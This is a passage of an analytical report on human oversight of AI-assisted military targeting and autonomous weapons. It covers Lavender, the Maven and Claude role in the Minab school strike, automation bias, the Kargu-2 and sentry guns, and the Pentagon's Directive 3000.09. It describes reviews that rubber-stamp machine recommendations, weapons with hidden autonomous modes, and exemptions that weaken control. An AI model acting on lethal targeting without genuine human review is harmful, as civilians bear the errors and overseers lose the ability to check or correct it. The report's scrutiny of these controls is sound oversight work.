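Air-defence crews have little time because the threat is approaching them. Officers who choose people and buildings to bomb can often take longer, so a hurried review is harder to justify.

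In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, software that the Israeli military had used in Gaza to rate how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the military had authorised routine use of its lists after a sample check found them about 90% accurate. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, and the main check before an attack was confirming that the target was a man. The sources said that officers could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

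If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it, though the military did not attack everyone listed. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could go through the whole list in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal criteria. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the sources are anonymous and the military has not published its review records. But the two accounts of the human's role differ less than they seem to, because a rule that an analyst must examine every target sets no minimum time, and an officer might formally comply with it in 20 seconds.

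### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir supplies the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps officers find and prioritise targets. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek).

One of the buildings hit that day was a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission found that two US cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182.

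Several news organisations have reported, mostly citing unnamed officials, that US records still listed the school as a military facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. Human review had therefore failed repeatedly before the war began, when staff were not short of time.

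Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders also had warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, but approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The warnings were built into the software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

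Bloomberg's sources, as cited by EconoTimes, said that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some Central Command staff had trusted such recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. The accounts are compatible if officers accepted the recommendation and ignored the warning about the data behind it.

More accurate image recognition might not have prevented the strike. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. But the building at Minab was exactly where the records placed it, although its use had changed.

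Officials have not publicly explained who approved the target or what that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic that was running within Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any,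 Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. A supplier that does not know whether its model contributed to a strike cannot confirm from its own evidence that a human made the decision, so it relies on the military's word, as the public does.

An investigator from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November 2026, 271 days after the strike. A US official told CNN that the release was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That may be true, but Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections, which have since passed. CNN's sources said that, as of early July, leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike.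 A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced it.

### How many minutes for each target?

If R people reviewed targets continuously for all 24 hours of the first day, they had 1,440 × R minutes between them. That is an average of 1.44 × R minutes of one person's time for each of the 1,000 targets.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target if all work 24 hours | Minutes per target if each works 12 hours |
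|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 72 | 36 |
| 200 | 288 | 144 |

Requiring two people to check each target would halve these figures. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to review targets. His description seems fair with ten reviewers, but with 200 the average is nearly five hours per target.

The calculation cannot show which figure is closest to the truth, because the Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers. Officers may have approved many of the targets weeks before the war, when they had more time. Targets that appeared during the fighting may have received only a few seconds each. The time available also doesn't show how long reviewers actually spent on each target. At the 20 seconds per target that Abraham's source described, one person could approve all 1,000 in about five and a half hours.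 Even a full day of review would have been little help with the Minab target if its file still described a military base.

### Automation bias

Even with enough time and good information, a reviewer may give too much weight to the machine's answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. People may act on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other evidence, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

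Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested for automation bias among doctors in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from an OpenAI model. Half received the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

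The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the gap came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, the doctors who received it scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The doctors had 12.5 minutes per case, close to what ten reviewers working around the clock would have per target if they reviewed 1,000 targets a day.

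The trial was small, and a doctor with a written case is in a different position from an officer in a war. Part of the gap may also reflect the loss of good advice, because the comparison group received sound advice rather than no advice. Still, the doctors were trained professionals who knew the model could be wrong and were free to ignore it. A military that relies on training alone to keep its reviewers independent should expect some of them to miss errors.

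### The case for judgment exercised earlier

Horowitz thinks it is a mistake to focus on the final moment. On this view, humans exercise judgment when a commander authorises the use of force and when an operator launches a weapon that has passed its tests. Existing guided weapons do not have continuous human oversight either. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target in an area without communications. A commander has still authorised force and a pilot has still fired the missile, so the only difference from today is a better seeker.

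In a harder example, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft into a war zone with orders to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft launch missiles at the bombers they identify, and the commander remains accountable for the result. Horowitz would stop using the language of loops because it leads people to expect more supervision than many weapons have ever had.

The air-defence inquiries give this view considerable support. Narrower missile criteria and a full set of IFF codes would probably have protected the Tornado better than requiring the Patriot crew to think harder in the one minute they had. On the *Vincennes*, a human made the decision at the last moment and got it wrong.

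Earlier judgment works best where a commander can foresee what the weapon will encounter. Horowitz accepts that this is easier with ships and aircraft than on land, and expects that an autonomous tank would need much more human oversight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) goes further and argues that humans must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat. As a US Army Ranger officer in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. All the reports had supported the same conclusion. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the information, but still wants a person to decide. The episode is awkward evidence for that view because a person decided and was wrong, though it also shows someone taking responsibility at once.

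A public promise of earlier human judgment has a different weakness, which is that a government can hardly ever break it. A commander authorises almost every military operation, so officials could describe nearly any strike, including the one on the school, as the product of human judgment. To test that claim, an outsider would need the rules of engagement, the software's criteria, the test results and the age of the intelligence behind the target.

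### What a checkable promise would state

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. A promise that outsiders or cleared inspectors could check would have to specify:

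- whether the human selects the target, approves each strike or only has the power to stop one
- when the promise does not apply, for example in automatic mode or after the radio link fails
- who reviews targets, how many one person may handle in an hour and the minimum time for each
- what evidence the reviewer must consult apart from the machine's recommendation, and how old it may be
- who may override a warning, and whether that person must record a reason
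- what the system logs, including the information on the screen and the time that each reviewer spent, and who outside the chain of command may read the logs
- how soon the government will publish its findings after a strike kills civilians

The extra staff need not cost much. A minimum of ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or 14 officers each working one 12-hour shift. Fresh imagery and specialists in civilian harm would cost more. Armed forces could show an inspector with a security clearance any limits they need to keep secret.

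An inspector could test whether reviewers are thinking, which minimum review times and logs would not show, by mixing deliberately faulty files into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. One such file might identify a clinic as the barracks it used to be. If reviewers approved 5 of 20 faulty files, human review would have a measured failure rate of 25%.

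## Can outsiders check what makers say about armed drones and sentry guns?

Testing reviewers is useful only if the weapon waits for their decision before firing. Makers of several armed drones and sentry guns have promised that their weapons wait, though the same hardware could, or might be able to, fire without anyone's approval. Outsiders can compare what a maker told buyers with what it told the public, and occasionally examine wreckage.

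### How one weapon can be two

Two drones with warheads can have identical airframes, cameras, chips and recognition software even if one is an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms and the other is semi-autonomous. On both, the software might find objects in the camera's picture, label them as trucks or people, rank them and steer towards one, then check for permission to attack before the final dive. The drone is semi-autonomous if permission has to come from an operator who has picked that target, and autonomous if a match with a stored target type is enough.

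An operator may be able to switch a weapon between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation with a menu setting, and an engineer can do it with a software update. According to Just Security, militaries field some weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of doctrine and policy, although the weapons could operate fully autonomously. A commander can change such a policy with an order, without modifying the weapon.

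The hardest difference to spot between drones is what they do when they lose their radio link. One drone may abort the attack, while another of the same model carries on and chooses a target itself. They behave the same way until the link is jammed, so a buyer who watches a demonstration with a good link can't tell which kind of drone it is.

### Two South Korean sentry guns

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin finished developing the SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras and pattern-recognition software, in 2006. Its public position was that a person always decides whether to fire. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the development team, told an engineers' institute that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot", which is a rule for using the gun. In 2010 a company spokesperson, Huh Kwang-hak, went further and made a claim about its engineering, saying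 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, took Yoo's wording as a hint that the gun could make the decision itself. That is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same about a gun with no automatic mode. Velez-Green also noted that a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations had all said the gun had such a mode. But they could all have repeated one mistake, and Velez-Green concluded that "we cannot be sure".

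Velez-Green added that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode, because activists had already given them bad press over "killer robots". Samsung would therefore have denied having such a mode whether or not it existed, so the denial is not evidence that it didn't.

Samsung's sales material gives the denial some support. *SGR series*, Samsung Techwin's undated brochure for the closely related SGR-1, offers automatic tracking of targets but describes the weapon as an optional, remotely operated extra that an operator could fire while strike teams were on their way. A company selling a gun that could fire automatically would normally mention that to buyers. But the SGR-1 is a different model, and Samsung also aimed the brochure at airports, power plants and historic sites, whose managers are unlikely to want a machine gun that fires by itself.

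*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also supports the denial. SIPRI wrote that the gun could reportedly only alert its crew, which had to include at least an operator and a commander. SIPRI and Velez-Green disagree even about where the gun was used. Velez-Green cited reports of a test in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas in 2010 and of several working units. SIPRI wrote that South Korea never fielded the gun there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons in the zone, but tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq and later retired it. Specialists who cannot agree on whether the gun stood on a closely watched border are unlikely to be able to establish its software settings.

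DODAAM, another South Korean company, has been much more open about its Super aEgis II, a turret with a heavy machine gun that can reportedly detect a person 3 km away in daylight. The original design carried out every step by itself, including questioning and warning intruders through a loudspeaker. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM revised the turret to offer three modes. In the human-in-the-loop mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. In the second mode the operator is on the loop, and in the third nobody supervises the turret in real time.

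The buyers had good reason to worry, because the Super aEgis II turret recognises people mainly by heat and movement and so cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The customers reportedly wanted it to guard air bases where their own staff worked. DODAAM told buyers and the public much the same thing. *Super aEgis II Robot*, Army Guide's listing for the arms trade, specifies "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety". The company also told the public that every current user had chosen the human-in-the-loop mode. SIPRI repeated that assurance in 2017, based on a 2015 BBC article.

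The assurance concerns what customers do, which DODAAM does not control. The password can stop a careless guard or an intruder, but not the owner, who decides who knows it. StrategyPage (2020) reported that customers could get most of the safety features modified so that the software could fire the gun after detecting someone. It also said it was unclear whether the turret had ever shot anyone in automatic mode. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the two reported export customers, could have changed the setting at any time since 2015 without telling anyone.

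### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. Its maker, the Turkish state-owned company STM, advertised its autonomy for several years. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017 Kargu 2 multi-rotor attack UAV launched by STM* described "autonomous or manual modes" and deep-learning software that could classify vehicles and people. MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) carried what appears to be STM's sales text, including the phrase "autonomous and precise hit". The promotional text in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* still advertised both modes in November 2020.

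The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported on violations of the arms embargo. One paragraph of its report concerned the spring of 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, larger armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" like the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. A loitering munition is a drone that can wait over an area before crashing into a target. The panel added that these autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

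The panel did not establish that a robot had hunted people on its own, though many news outlets took its account as the first such case. The panel's use of "or" makes it unclear which machines attacked which convoys. A drone that does not require a data link may still have had one, with an operator watching. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, and in an annex it labelled the drone simply a loitering munition.

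Even the reported casualties are doubtful. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a 2021 analysis by The Verge that was careful about most of these gaps but said Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drones. In the panel's text, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military contacts, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* pointed out that the panel had worked mostly at a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and that nobody could easily tell whether the drones were fully autonomous without intercepting their radio signals. Turkey could have helped, but the panel complained that Turkey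 had not given detailed answers to enquiries about arms supplies.

The Verge's experts disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning selected the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that crews could use the drone autonomously but saw no proof that they had. He also noted that missiles and howitzers had struck the same forces.

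In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argued that the whole debate missed the important issue, which is whether the drone could spare civilians and people trying to surrender. In his view, a commander might deal with much of the difficulty by using it only where no civilians are present. This is a reasonable view of the law, but it does not help establish whether STM's assurances are true, because STM promised a human operator and not merely a lawful attack.

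STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, responded that the drone attacks only after an operator presses a button, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, argued instead that an autonomous attack was impossible because the Turkish armed forces had a clear mechanism for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Demir's argument rests on Turkish procedure, so it proves nothing if a Libyan crew was operating the drone.

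STM also changed its sales text. *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, an STM brochure that seems to date from August 2021, describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator" and only the navigation as fully autonomous. STM may have meant this all along, since buyers could understand an "autonomous mode" as one for flying and tracking, but that reading is harder to apply to the phrase "autonomous and precise hit". The new wording could not alter the drones that STM had already delivered.

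On its current product page, *KARGU*, STM still promises a human operator but also advertises swarms that recognise, classify and track objects and share out prioritised targets. The system therefore has every part of an autonomous weapon except permission to strike. STM also still uses the language of autonomy with customers. Yaylali reports in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* that the company confirmed an unnamed NATO country would deploy the drones as part of an "autonomous systems project".

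### Anduril's Altius and the meaning of "on the loop"

Anduril has described human control of its Altius drone differently to different audiences. Its marketing refers to an "operator on the loop", while its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person approves every strike. Just Security reports both descriptions, but they come from the company, so neither is independent evidence of how crews use the drone.

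Buyers and the public may have heard different descriptions of the same arrangement. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of these drones, uses a scale based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a person who approves attacks on targets that the system has found is "on" the loop. Most writers would call that person "in" the loop, so a buyer who reads "on the loop" cannot tell whether the Altius waits for approval. Asking what happens if the operator does nothing would be clearer. The operator has a real power of approval if the drone does not attack, but only a veto if it does.

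The number of drones matters as well, because Anduril promotes teams of autonomous systems under one person's command. If a team of 12 finds 12 targets within two minutes, an operator who must approve every strike has an average of ten seconds for each. An army that bought the drones so that one person could command many of them will be tempted to stop requiring approval and only let the operator veto strikes, which may take no more than a change of setting.

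### What wreckage can reveal

Russia's V2U drone shows how much investigators can learn from physical evidence. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming makes radio control impossible. Ukraine's agencies are well placed to examine fallen Russian drones, but they belong to one side in the war and can choose what to publish.

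An investigator who reaches a V2U drone soon after an attack can learn from the wreckage what it carried. If it had no receiver of any kind, no operator could have approved the strike after launch, though someone might have chosen the target beforehand. A receiver shows only that an operator could have sent a command.

Video is weaker evidence. In Kallenborn's words, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", and the same is true of a V2U. Footage recorded at a ground station proves that pictures were reaching it, but not that anyone there gave an order.

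Radio silence during a drone's final approach is consistent with an autonomous attack, but the drone could also have lost its link after an operator picked the target, been flying to fixed coordinates, or been steered by its pilot through a fibre-optic cable.

Recovered chips are the most promising evidence. A fast processor shows that the drone could have run image-recognition software, though a semi-autonomous drone may need the same chip to follow a target its operator has picked. The memory is more useful, if it survives the explosion and the investigator can decrypt it. It may hold the program, the list of target types, the mission file and perhaps a log of commands.

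An example with invented numbers shows how much these findings differ in value. In this example, the investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the drone chose its own target.

| Finding | Chance of the finding if the drone chose | Chance of the finding if an operator chose | Updated belief that the drone chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor fast enough for image recognition | 100% | 80% | 56% |
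| No radio signal in the final approach | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Mission file listing only a type of target | 80% | 5% | 94% |

Each updated figure is the chance in the second column divided by the sum of the second and third. Finding both the fast processor and the radio silence would raise the belief only to 66%, if the two are independent. The mission file is stronger evidence than both together because a drone whose operator had picked a target would seldom carry such a file.

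Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the quadcopter attacks on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how even the mission file could mislead an investigator. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could still correct course after losing the signal, and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision. An investigator who recovered a radio-silent drone with a capable processor and a list of aircraft types might conclude that it had chosen the target alone. If the operator had picked a particular group of aircraft, however, the drone would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the best evidence of that choice might be in the operator's console, hundreds of kilometres away.

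The data on a recovered chip also covers only one drone on one day. The maker may have changed the software for the next batch, and an order to use a particular mode may never have passed through the drone. Unless designers build in tamper-evident records, the investigator must also trust everyone who handled the memory earlier. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* largely set aside the technical side of human control because open sources disclose too little about what these drones can do and armies' rules for using them.

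### The case for keeping modes secret

Makers can reply that secrecy protects the soldiers who depend on their weapons. An enemy who knows that a drone aborts when it loses its link will buy more jammers, and one who knows which shapes the drone recognises will disguise its vehicles. For sentry guns, Velez-Green argued that attackers who crossed the border at several points at once could overwhelm operators who must approve every shot. South Korea therefore gains if North Korean commanders suspect that the SGR-A1 can fire by itself, even though Samsung says it cannot.

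This is a strong argument for hiding radio frequencies, time limits and lists of targets, but a weak one for hiding whether an automatic mode exists, since STM advertised one for three years and DODAAM's is in a trade listing. A maker could publish that fact, along with who can switch the mode on, and show the remaining details to an inspector with a security clearance. It is harder to decide whether to publish what the weapon does when it loses its link, because the answer would help an enemy with a jammer. But an enemy who tries jamming the weapon, or captures a few intact, may learn the answer anyway, and secrecy would then keep it only from the public.

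## How firmly do governments' own rules and declarations bind them?

A government that buys a drone or a sentry gun can examine the weapon itself and make rules about which modes its crews may use, so it need not rely on the maker's word. Under the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode generally needs the same senior approval as one that is always autonomous. A gun like the Super aEgis II, which can fire with nobody supervising it, would apparently need that approval even if the US Army planned to keep an operator in the loop.

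A flow chart in the same document is looser and requires no senior review for a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". An officer could use the chart to argue that a gun with an automatic mode needs no review if nobody intends to switch that mode on.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it, and Horowitz says the omission was intentional. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

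A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, but most listeners would take the statement as a promise that somebody approves each strike. The Pentagon could break that promise without violating the directive.

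The rule sets a loose standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. An inspector could test this by ordering a drone to search a particular valley for 20 minutes, jamming its radio and placing a tempting target in the next valley. The directive also requires:

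- realistic tests against an enemy who adapts
- controls that show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to turn its functions off
- protection against tampering
- new tests after software changes, to check that critical safety features still work

The text promises to minimise failures, but adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That is reasonable for a weapon, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how much risk is acceptable.

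The testing rules also depend on staff to apply them. The directive assigns much of this work to the Pentagon's operational test office, which sets standards for realistic tests and approves major programmes' test plans. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year. The Pentagon thus greatly reduced its capacity to check weapons without changing the directive, although staffing later partly recovered.

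AI weapons must also follow the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects about a related set of tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

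### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Three officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research and engineering. This second group must verify, among other things, that tests have shown the weapon to be reliable in realistic conditions and that lawyers have completed a review. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

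Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on how the military intends to use it. Just Security mentions a reported Pentagon project, Whiplash, to create autonomous armed jet skis. The table shows how the rules would apply to a hypothetical armed boat of that sort.

| Intended use of the boat | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator picks each enemy vessel, and the boat has no autonomous mode | No |
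| The boat finds and attacks enemy vessels by itself | Yes, twice |
| The boat shoots down drones that attack it, while an operator supervises | No |
| The boat fires at people by itself, even in self-defence | Yes, twice |
| The boat stops enemy engines with a non-lethal microwave beam by itself | No |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles that defend themselves was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, then at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. He imagined a robot dog carrying supplies and an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior official having reviewed the cannon. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

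The 2023 text also exempts networked defences located away from the base they protect. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may keep firing after it loses contact with its supervisor. That reading is doubtful, because the exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which must be designed so that an operator can stop them. The directive does not make clear whether a weapon still qualifies after the link fails.

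The officials who would conduct the senior review are also the ones who may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that restriction, but the practical effect may be small because another paragraph still requires lawyers to review every weapon the military intends to buy.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to mines, even though a mine explodes without a person deciding when.

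### What is known about the reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations: no programme had combined enough autonomy and lethality to require review, or any that did had received a waiver. A third possibility is that programme managers had classified every candidate as exempt. The 2023 directive calls for officials to document each exemption, so the Pentagon should by now have a record of which weapons are exempt and why, but the public cannot see it.

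Officials have since become less forthcoming, and from early 2023 they declined to say whether any particular weapon had been reviewed. In August a senior Pentagon expert said the review process under the updated directive had started, but could not say much about it because "it's not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A month later a spokesperson again refused to discuss individual weapons, without giving a reason.

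The public knows that there had been no reviews by March 2019 and that some review activity had begun by August 2023, but not of any approval, refusal or waiver. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that no reports suggested the US military was fielding offensive autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied it.

The Pentagon has a good reason not to name weapons under review, since an enemy could learn what to prepare for. That reason hardly applies to totals. The 2019 answer in effect gave a total of zero, and nobody has shown that it did any harm. If the Pentagon published an annual count of reviews, refusals and waivers, the public could see whether the reviewers ever say no, and an enemy would learn little. Congress has required the Pentagon to give its defence committees more than this, but committee members may not be free to share it.

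### Is the directive a serious control?

People who know the senior review process well differ on how demanding it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 reissue, called it "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, calls it a simple checklist, based on existing rules, that any decent weapon should be able to pass.

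If Horowitz is right, the review adds few new standards, but it is still useful because three senior officials must put their approval on record and can expect some of the blame if the weapon kills the wrong people. They also have an interest in making sure the weapon works, because one that picks its own targets badly may pick American ones, as Patriot did in 2003. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not too worried about a rewrite, since he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability protects US troops better than it protects foreign civilians.

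Horowitz's account also contains evidence that the directive has restrained people more than its wording requires. Many people inside the Pentagon believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons, and he complains that fear of the bureaucracy still holds programmes back. But this restraint rests partly on a misunderstanding that Horowitz wants to clear up, and once he succeeds, the directive will restrain programmes only as much as the reviewers do.

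The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons made approval easier to seek. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the 2012 text, told Breaking Defense that the old directive had not explained whom to approach or how to start a review. The new one added a flow chart and a working group to advise programme managers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give them "a green light". Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint", a fair description because the directive does not rule out any weapon.

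Human Rights Watch made the most detailed case against the directive. It objects mainly that nobody knows what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides, that officials can waive the reviews, and that the reviews are secret. The directive also binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Some of Human Rights Watch's complaints about wording are less convincing. It noted that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout, but the Pentagon's style guide rules out "shall". It also worried that a new definition of "unintended engagement" might leave out harm to civilians who were not the target, but the definition expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage. Its objection to the phrase "sufficient confidence" is stronger. The phrase appears six times in the 2023 version and never in the old one, which said that procedures should "ensure" a robust system. The new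 phrase is more honest, because no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail, but the Pentagon alone decides what is sufficient.

Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" and autonomous weapons that target people. The first rule has the same weakness as the Pentagon's, because governments could disagree about what counts as meaningful. The second is much more precise, so an inspector who found human figures among a drone's target types would have strong evidence of a breach.

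### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, meant to speed up military use of AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the haste. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether adversaries might trigger an accident so that an ally would close its bases to American troops, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group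 had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

These are good questions to ask about a promise of behaviour, because most of them have to be answered with evidence rather than reassurance. A list of the staff working on civilian harm, for instance, would be easy to check.

There is also a reasonable case for revising the directive often. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. The 2023 text could stay in force for up to ten years, and drones in Ukraine changed greatly while it was in effect. But with yearly reviews, people can rely on a limit in the directive for about a year at most.

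The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. No new version had become public by 2 December, and Vincent's report of that date on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention one. The 2023 text therefore appears to be still in force. The Pentagon might have changed the text without announcing it, but the law would then require it to notify the defence committees within 30 days. Gallego had feared a rushed rewrite, so he may not object to the delay.

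*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September telling officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks, and saying that "self-imposed restrictions" will not hold up protection against drones. Delay can certainly get people killed when drones are attacking a base, and many such defences would be exempt from senior review anyway. But Directive 3000.09 is also a self-imposed restriction, so the memo may well make reviewers less willing to hold up an autonomous weapon.

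### Britain's demanding definition

For years the British government said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This was simpler than the Pentagon's assurance, and it sounded like a promise not to build the kind of weapon that the Pentagon merely reviews.

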